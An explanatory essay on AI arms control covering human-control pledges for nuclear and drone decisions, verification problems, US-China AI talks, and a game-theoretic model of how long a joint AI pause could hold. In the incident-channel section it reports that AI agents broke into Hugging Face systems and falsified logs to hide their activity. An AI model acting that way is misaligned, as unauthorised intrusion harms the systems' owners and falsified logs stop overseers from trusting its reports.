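OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily stopped training or releasing some of their models. Governments have instead pledged to limit what their armed forces let software do. Under these pledges, the armed forces keep their computers, models and weapons, but a person must make certain decisions. They can break a pledge by changing code or a standing order, so a rival has even less to inspect than it had with Iran's centrifuges or Russia's warheads.

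### Who decides on a nuclear launch

At a 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to make the same declaration. China came close that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join them.

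Before a launch, sensors pick up something that may be a missile, analysts judge what it is, officers brief the leader, the leader chooses, and crews carry out the order. The 2022 declaration covers all of these steps, whereas Biden and Xi spoke only of the leader's choice. A government could let software judge the radar data, leave its leader three minutes to read the result, and still say truthfully that a human had decided.

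Congress made the American pledge somewhat firmer in December 2024, when it included a similar principle in its annual defence act as a statement of policy. A later Congress can change that statement, and foreigners can't see whether the people in a command bunker follow it.

If the American account is right, Xi and President Trump went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site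 Centrum.cz. It described the two countries guarding against AI's security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

The agreement with Trump covers far more than Biden's did, but it is vaguer. The governments have not said which actions count as major or how much a person must do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists nuclear risk reduction among the statement's subjects, but not AI.

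### Evidence for a promise about procedure

Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not whether an officer or a program starts the launch sequence. An inspector in the command post could watch officers at their desks and perhaps read the code, but technicians could install another version after she left. Even a government that kept its promise would probably refuse the inspection, because detailed knowledge of its command system would help an enemy jam or deceive it.

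A state can hide how much control humans have over its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, a system it built in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Once switched on in a crisis, Perimeter checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If it detected both, it could pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners had considered leaving the officers out. The American analyst Bruce Blair described the system publicly only in 1993, about eight years after it entered service. It is debatable whether Perimeter kept humans in control, because the decision could fall to a few officers cut off from everyone else.

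Partial evidence is available. Military doctrine states who may authorise a launch, and training manuals show whether crews practise refusing a doubtful order. Test records could show that the system sends no launch message unless a person acts, even when sensors fail or give false alarms. Foreign observers or eavesdroppers could time decisions during exercises. If orders repeatedly went out within seconds of a simulated warning, nobody would have had time to think. Procurement papers may show whether the military is buying consoles for human operators or paying to have those consoles removed.

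All of this evidence comes from the government that made the pledge, except what its rivals intercept. The Soviet planners interviewed about strategy in the early 1990s did not mention biological weapons, so documents that show no breach are weak evidence of compliance. Evidence of a breach would be more informative. A contract for a fully automatic launch system would prove that the government had broken its pledge, but the lack of one in the published budget would not prove compliance.

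A better reason to believe the nuclear pledge is that leaders have little to gain from breaking it, as with Russian uranium in the earlier example. No president wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war in his name. This small gain also makes the pledge a weak signal, because even a hostile government would want to keep control of its own weapons. Cheating becomes more tempting when a government fears that a first strike could kill its leaders before they can respond, and that fear led to Perimeter.

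### The same drone under two sets of software

The difficulty is much greater with conventional weapons, because a nuclear power has few launch authorities but may have hundreds of thousands of drones.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, deploying and using lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on rules for them. The leading military powers did not take up the idea. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

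The United States allows such weapons after a review. Under the January 2023 version of a Pentagon directive, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before it reaches the troops. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the mission. A deputy secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent. This policy is more practical than a moratorium, because reviewers can treat a missile-defence gun on a ship differently from a drone over a city. But the Pentagon reviews its own weapons, largely in secret, so a rival can't learn which ones passed.

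China told the UN in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its definition covered only weapons that had several features at once, including that nobody could stop them once they had started, and few generals would want such a weapon. Russia's missile moratorium had a similar flaw, since it left out the missile that worried its rivals. More recently, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, but the reported terms don't limit any particular weapon.

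All these rules depend on software. A small attack drone, for example, might carry a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge. In one setting, an operator picks a vehicle on a screen and the drone steers itself into it, even if the enemy jams the radio. In another, the operator draws a box on a map and the drone attacks anything inside it that its program classifies as a tank. The airframe, camera and charge are the same in both settings, and a technician can switch between them with a cable.

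| What the operator does | What the drone does | Under a ban on machine-selected targets | Under the American directive | Under the Trump-Xi understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one target | Steers itself to it | Allowed | Allowed without the senior review | Probably satisfied |
| Confirms a target that the drone proposes | Finds it, then attacks | Allowed, even if the operator confirms everything | Allowed without the senior review | Probably satisfied |
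| Marks an area and a type of target | Selects targets and attacks | Forbidden | Usually allowed only after the senior review | Unclear |

The last cell is unclear because, as Centrum.cz points out, the administration has not said whether a commander must confirm each strike or may approve the whole operation once.

**An inspector who photographed the drone in its crate could not tell which row it belonged to.** Examining its software would tell her only about that drone on that day. The best evidence would be a record, stored at the time, of the camera footage, the program's proposals and when a person pressed the button. But the army that fired the drone would hold that record, and it has little reason to reveal its tactics in wartime. It also has a strong reason to switch settings mid-war, because a drone that loses its radio link to jamming can't wait for permission.

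American policy is moving toward more such weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would protect human accountability and judgement, but Congress has not passed them. The new command does not contradict what Bessent described, because a human could still approve each of its major operations.

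### Promising not to use an advantage

All these pledges concern existing AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise about AI that nobody has built. They start from the claim that the United States might one day have AI so far ahead of everyone else's that it could get its way on any question and stay in that position indefinitely. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that it is possible, since the United States would have to be able to survive nuclear retaliation, but they worry that another government might believe it is. That government might fear that the United States would use the advantage to end its existence as an independent state, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", and might attack first.

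They propose that the United States reduce this risk by showing that it would not trample anyone, even if it could. The United States would limit only its use of the technology and would go on building it, so a rival that objected to the technology itself would gain nothing. The two researchers treat not building it as a separate option.

An invented calculation shows why a fairly weak assurance might be enough. Let $p$ be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that such an advantage is possible at all, $r$ the chance that America would get it if it were possible, and $s$ the chance that America would then trample the rival. If being trampled costs the rival $L$ and a preventive war costs it $W$, and if the war would certainly stop the American programme, the rival does better by attacking while

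$$p \times r \times s \times L > W.$$

Suppose that $L$ is 100 and $W$ is 8. A rival that is sure of the first two points attacks unless it puts $s$ below 8 per cent, and an American speech is unlikely to persuade it that $s$ is that low. If it puts $p$ and $r$ at one half each, it attacks unless it puts $s$ below 32 per cent. Lowering its estimate of $s$ from 40 to 30 per cent would then prevent the war. Patell and Guest make the same argument without the figures, and add that the rival need not trust America for ever, because it may expect to catch up.

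They describe two ways of making the promise credible. The United States could send costly signals, which they sort into the same four kinds as Quek, or it could take steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Their more practical proposals include diplomacy, changes in who handles powerful AI and under what rules, and a role for American law on war powers. They would also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want a model to behave. Hardware might prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. More speculative ideas, such as leaving something in escrow with a third party, depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

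Patell and Guest also answer two likely objections. The first is that a government pledge might seem to come from the wrong party, since companies are building advanced AI in the United States. They reply that the government can buy what the companies make, and that foreign officers may not see much difference between the two. They cite research showing that Chinese military writers repeatedly treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as part of American state power. The second objection is that reassurance does an enemy a favour. They reply that the United States itself benefits from avoiding a war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win.

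Patell and Guest themselves raise a harder objection, which is that the promise would have to hold after America had become too strong for anyone to punish a breach. Fearon's leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty, and that advantage would remove most penalties. Other governments hold each other to their word because they expect to deal with each other again, but a country that has overpowered its rivals no longer needs their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary if the deception worked. Sums of money that look enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

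Intentions can also change. An election may replace the people who made the promise, and those who remain may come to like power more than they expected. Patell and Guest accept that their mechanisms would probably not fully reassure a rival that is convinced America will gain the advantage and wants to use it.

In principle, this objection doesn't apply to foreclosure guarantees, because they don't rely on anyone's later goodwill. In practice, most of those available now are software, so they have the same problem as the drone. A government could publish a specification that forbids its models to attack another state's institutions, then run a different model in a classified data centre. The proposal is most useful when a rival is already unsure and looking for a reason not to attack, and much less useful when the rival has made up its mind.

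Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, gave an assurance similar to the one the paper describes, though he was talking about China policy in general. The Korea Times reports that he said on 1 December that the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China" or regime change, and that it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Beijing may welcome the assurance, but Colby gave up nothing by offering it.

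### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. According to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Xi's state visit later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still calls it artificial intelligence.

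Trump had set low expectations. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

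The governments did not say what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

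Suppose that American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The US government could call to say it was an accident, but an attacker could say the same, so it would need to offer evidence, most obviously computer logs. Those may not be reliable either, since VOA reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A direct line between the governments would still save hours of confusion, and a government that used it before the other side noticed anything would gain some credit for candour.

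The US and Chinese militaries have also talked more. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters between their forces. They have not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents. Talks about these encounters are easier than talks about software because the crews of ships and aircraft that come too close can see each other.

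Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November and, according to the Chinese summary in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised closer cooperation on AI. They announced no major breakthrough, and Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without describing any. Bessent's statement about human control is the most specific result so far.

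The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed a separate date, 27 November, for a session of the formal dialogue. It remains unclear whether they held it or what it produced.

Neither government has offered a freeze on training, on releasing models or on any class of AI weapon in these exchanges. In the days before the summit, Washington tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development, but she belongs to the opposition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He still sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure,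 which lowers fear without settling the dispute.

### The case for not holding back

"We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC. In his view, Chinese models are behind current AI attacks, and America's best defence is for its own laboratories to keep working at the frontier. By this reasoning, a pause would weaken the defender while the attacker carried on. The United States would also be trading a measurable lead for a Chinese promise to pause that outsiders might be unable to verify.

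America's lead may also make talks possible. Trump considers the stakes very high ("whoever wins SI wins"), and Chan thinks he approves of the AI discussions partly because he believes America is ahead. A president who thought he was losing might see every proposal as a trap.

That last claim undermines the others. If winning decides everything, China has every reason to use any means it has to prevent an American victory, which is the fear that Patell and Guest want to reduce. McGuire observes that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, so an American decision to press on may only speed up the race. The argument for staying ahead is strongest against an unverified freeze on development, which would require a large sacrifice and might bring nothing in return. It applies less to human control. Bessent treats the race and the pledge on military decisions as separate matters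 and sees no conflict in pursuing both.

He is probably right about a nuclear launch. In ordinary combat the two are harder to separate, because a drone that waits for its operator may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI in order to act faster than its enemies. He expects that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure will rely on AI recommendations, and lethal mistakes will recur until one is bad enough to make everyone reconsider.

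## How long a two-country AI pause could hold

Plan A is the most detailed account of how the United States and China could pause AI development together. The AI Futures Project introduced this scenario in *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the pause it describes would last five years. Four months later, *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), modelled how long such a pause could last if either country could cheat in secret. In the paper's main example, the two countries stop finding the agreement worthwhile after about nineteen months.

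### What Plan A proposes

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They let AI advance under joint limits until 2035, pause at the level of the best human experts, and resume development in 2040. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems research how to keep more capable ones safe.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explains how the two governments could proceed without having to trust each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The planners estimate that 98.5 per cent of existing chips could be traced, and calculate that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive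 advantage from them.

The planners themselves think Plan A is unlikely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, give the probability of Plan A or something like it as 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the individual planners' estimates range from 3 to 15 per cent. He adds that, in their own analysis, the planners estimate about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. His main objection is that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on.

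That complaint is fair, but Gan's question is narrower. He assumes that two governments are willing to consider a pause and asks whether each would still gain by keeping it, once it has paid for monitoring and thought about cheating. (He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says that he checked all of it himself.)

### One country stopping alone

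Gan begins with a leader that halts while a follower carries on. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives examples from China, where companies train models on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Call that share $d$. Let $u$ be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment when the leader halts. The follower then catches up after

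$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{d}$$

months.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the follower is 100 points, or six months, behind the leader and has been keeping pace. It then gains 100 points every six months, or 16.7 a month. About 13.3 of these come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, which makes $d$ about 0.133 and $u$ about 3.9. When the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month. After six months it is still 31 points behind and has slowed to about 7.5 points a month. It covers the rest in another six months, mostly through its own research, so it catches up 12 months after the leader stops.

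This is the simplest version of the model. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models, and Gan has to set $d$ to 10.6 per cent to get the same 12 months. At that value, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

The 12 months are an input to the model, not a finding. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan used a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from this source to calculate how much the follower must rely on diffusion for both to be true. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simple formula puts diffusion at 58 per cent of the follower's progress for an eight-month lead and 94 per cent for a four-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly.

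A leader can use those 12 months to make its models safer. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80 per cent chance of a catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. A 12-month halt by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers this to 29 per cent. Both figures rest on the assumption that the first country to reach top-expert AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without this assumption, the same halt lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on whether the leader could end that danger if it reached top-expert AI first.

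The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In this calibration, the leader needs to use only about 0.86 per cent of its compute for research to keep that pace, because the follower makes so little progress without copying.

Slowing down at the wrong time can make things worse, however. A rule that caps the danger in any one month slows the leader most when its models are already very capable. The follower, which has no such rule, catches up at that stage, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule would still seem to have worked if a government looked only at domestic risk.

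### What each country stands to gain

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same. A joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 per cent when the leader stops alone. But a joint pause can continue, whereas a leader pausing alone has to restart after a year or lose its lead. After 24 months of joint restraint, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 per cent, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

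Gan then turns the pause into a game. Each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret, and each combination has a payoff:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out, and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

He calculates these numbers from simpler ones. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control of the outcome is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth $0.9 \times (1+2) - 0.2 = 2.5$ to each country, and a successful breakout is worth $0.8 \times (1+4) - 0.8 = 3.2$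 to the country that advances.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because without monitoring each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. The difference of 1.5 is the most either would pay for monitoring, since a country that had to pay more would be better off racing.

### How much monitoring is enough

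In the model, inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ times a month. Each country gives up $27m$ of its payoff in advance for these inspections. If inspectors find the programme within the response window, the other country restarts its own, and the cheater receives a payoff of 1.0, as in an ordinary race, instead of 3.2.

Compared with keeping the agreement, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if inspectors don't find out in time and loses 1.5 if they do. As in the false-pledge example at the start, the expected gain from cheating falls to zero once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. With a response window of 12 months, inspectors have that chance if they take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. This level of inspection lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, but the agreement is still worth more to it than a race.

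For a window of $w$ months, the agreement works only if some rate of monitoring is high enough to deter and low enough to be worth buying:

$$\frac{0.383}{w} \le m \le \frac{1.5}{27}.$$

(The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, and it comes from the chance of a finding within the window, $1-e^{-mw}$.) The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the whole agreement is worth, so the countries won't pay for it.

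A 32 per cent chance of detection looks surprisingly low, and it should worry anyone relying on it, because an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. At this level of monitoring, cheating and compliance are both worth 2.5 on average, so a leader who avoids risk would be deterred. A leader who enjoyed risk, or who overestimated how well his programme was hidden, might cheat anyway and would probably succeed.

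More monitoring would help, but in this example the countries would not pay for much more. To keep a breakout's chance of success below 10 per cent over a 12-month window, each would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that the agreement is worth to it. Even if both spent the full 1.5, the most they would willingly spend, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about 51 per cent of the time.

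### Why the response window shrinks

All of this assumes a 12-month window, but the window shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.

The frozen models stay where they are, so the visible gap between the countries never changes. But a secret programme that starts a year into the pause has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and it covers the follower's share of the same distance sooner:

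| Month of the pause | Time to catch up after a breakout | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Would both still agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No, since a race is worth 1.0 |

The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Gan calls cooperation "supportable" up to that date, but warns that the date is a boundary for his chosen numbers, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Enough inspectors could still deter a breakout in month 24, but the countries would refuse to pay for them.

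A detection standard that is adequate at the start of a pause can become inadequate later, even if no one relaxes it. Suppose the two governments agree that inspectors must be able to detect a breakout within a year. If one country breaks out in month 12 of the pause and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but that country caught up more than a month before they detected the breakout.

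Russia's missile moratorium had a similar weakness, because Russia could develop missiles while promising not to deploy them. In Gan's model, each country can become better able to break out every month without intending to, simply by adding chips for commercial reasons. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would prevent this, but it would give up much of the economic benefit that makes a long pause tolerable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a joint halt, which could postpone superintelligence for decades. Any pause that long would need to address the growth of compute.

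### What moves the date

Changes to one assumption at a time move the last supportable date a long way:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
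| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. The 31.8-month figure understates how long the pause could hold, because the pause in the example is due to end after 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

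A slow response hurts a country because each month it spends restarting is a month it can't use, and the time available is already shrinking.

A pause between more similar rivals would hold for less time. A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one that relies on its own research does not. With the leader's compute, the second kind of follower would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, well below the critical window of 6.89 months, so the agreement could never start. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and the same two countries could at least start the agreement.

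When the countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead asks how large a lead would decide the contest. If a six-month lead were enough, no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. If it took a 12-month lead, the agreement would last until month 12.4.

The date also depends on how much control each country would expect if they raced, which is half in the main example. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from the agreement and more from breaking it, and the date would fall to month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would fall to month 2.9. A wide lead might give the leader more time to respond but also give the follower more reason to cheat. The model does not link these two effects, so it doesn't show which would matter more.

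The most useful variation for negotiators has both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it. In the simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent chance in his game, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. That small change makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the agreement lasts more than six months longer. He presents this as an illustration because he is applying a simulated reduction to an invented figure.

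The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because most projects contain some of both. It proposes that companies publish their safety research, so that any company that used its safety budget to improve a model would share the improvement with competitors. Two states might agree to publish safety research sooner than any other kind.

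### Findings that both sides accept

The payoffs are the weakest inputs. Gan writes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and that he also chose the other national figures for illustration. The reasoning from the payoffs to a date is sound, but the resulting date, month 18.9, is only as reliable as the payoffs.

The inspectors in the game are also better than any real ones. They never raise a false alarm, and both governments accept their findings immediately. Real accusations can be disputed for a long time, as those about Russia's cruise missile and China's alleged nuclear test were.

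In the model, a dispute of this sort has the same effect as a slow restart, because the compliant country loses time while it argues. At the baseline cost, a delay of more than about five months between a finding and a response would keep the agreement from starting. The compliant country could restart before the dispute is settled, but then a mistaken finding could begin the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

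Monitoring in this game also takes only money and effort. Gan acknowledges that he leaves out the danger of opening up to a rival, and he cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre to rule out secret training may also learn how to sabotage it, or how the company there trains its models.

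If each country in the example lost 0.5 in security by letting inspectors in, the agreement's value at month 6, after monitoring expenses, would fall from 1.49 to 0.99, slightly less than the value of a race. The pause would then hold until just before month 6 instead of month 18.9. A security loss above 0.64 would rule out the agreement from the start. Plan A proposes making nearly all AI research public so that inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal. The United States would have to give up more than China, since it has more unpublished methods to reveal.

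### Whether overtaking wins anything

In the game, a follower wins once it overtakes the frozen leader. This assumption that a temporary lead is decisive probably makes the agreement look more fragile than it is. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day does overtake a leader that still waits the full 36 months. But the follower then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. After the leader restarts on schedule, it passes the follower and reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6.

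In the game, a country can use a short lead before the race is over. It might, for example, break into the rival's data centres and stop it from restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's breakout would have achieved nothing, and the follower would have little reason to attempt it. It is unclear whether a lead of a few months would be enough to stop a rival in this way, and that matters more to the agreement than whether the critical window is six months or seven.

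Gan also treats each review date as a separate game. In practice, governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it once, so the agreement should last longer.

### A race can be too dangerous to threaten

The catastrophe risks in the game (10, 20 and 40 per cent) represent what governments might believe. They are far lower than the 80 per cent risk that Gan's simulation gives for a race. When he puts the simulated risks into the game, the agreement gets worse.

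Each country deters the other from cheating by threatening to restart its own AI development. At an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, restarting is worth $0.2 \times 3 - 0.8$, or $-0.2$, to a country that has caught the other cheating, while waiting is worth at least 0. That country would therefore rather let the cheater win than join a race that would probably destroy them both. The cheater can work this out too, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

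Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable again after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement is supportable only from then until month 10.4. Something other than deterrence has to sustain it for the first six months, and the model doesn't specify what.

The agreement does not last when the race is less dangerous, either. Gan also models a case where one country developing AI at full speed would face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. A race between the two then carries a 28 per cent chance, and restarting is a credible threat from the first day. But avoiding the race is worth much less, so the countries will pay for much less monitoring, and the agreement is supportable for only about three days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 5.3.

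The agreement therefore works best when governments think a race is dangerous enough to make sacrifices to avoid, but not so dangerous that they would never join one. The main example happens to fall in that range. Officials who tried to win support for a pause by describing the dangers of a race in the strongest terms might weaken the threat to join a race, which holds the pause together.

### What better information can't settle

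An earlier model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), examines, in Gan's summary, how the risk from a dangerous technology depends on the decisiveness of the race and on how much countries know about each other's capabilities when they choose how carefully to develop it. In Gan's game, by contrast, both countries know exactly how capable the other's declared models are, and the only thing they can't see is whether the other has secretly started again.

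Two countries might break an AI pause even if each could see everything the other did. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000) that two rivals who understand each other perfectly may still fight, because an advantage won today continues to benefit the winner in the future. Even a small chance of permanent control can outweigh years of peaceful sharing.

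Gan's inspectors reduce this temptation only because their findings come in time to take the advantage away. Even good monitoring does not guarantee cooperation, since racing remains an equilibrium of the game. A country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, whatever the inspectors might find. The model shows when a pause could hold, but it would still fail if both governments expected it to.

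### Plan A against the clock

Month 18.9 does not translate directly into a date for Plan A. Gan's pause begins at the Automated Coder, AI that can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A would pause later, when AI already surpasses the best human experts. By then the two countries would be much better at AI research, and his simulation does not extend past that point.

Plan A also differs in how evenly matched the rivals would be. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as wanting other companies and countries to catch up with the frontier during the slowdown, so that nobody has a monopoly on the most capable systems. That may well be good for the world, but in Gan's model near-equal rivals have the shortest windows and need the most monitoring. So if Plan A succeeded, its pause would by 2035 be harder to police than one between a clear leader and a distant follower.

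Plan A treats secret programmes as less of a threat because it considers a different kind of cheating. Its cheater has only the hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips and needs more than a decade to get from the agreed limit to a decisive advantage on its own. Gan's follower is not much stronger at the start, since its own research is worth about 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, but it catches up within a year because it is closing a six-month gap, mostly by copying. The two estimates are therefore compatible. The result again depends on how large a lead has to be to be decisive.

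The planners also worry about the growth of compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study the fire. The new data centres might help make AI safer, but if the agreement broke down, the race would resume with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo acknowledged this to Rodriguez and Cox, saying that the countries might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped.

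His remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the agreement if it collapses, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Gan's game does not include this option. Destroying data centres would not slow a cheater before it was detected, but it could make even a late discovery useful, because the cheater would lose many of the chips it was using. The threat would have to be believable, though, and a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

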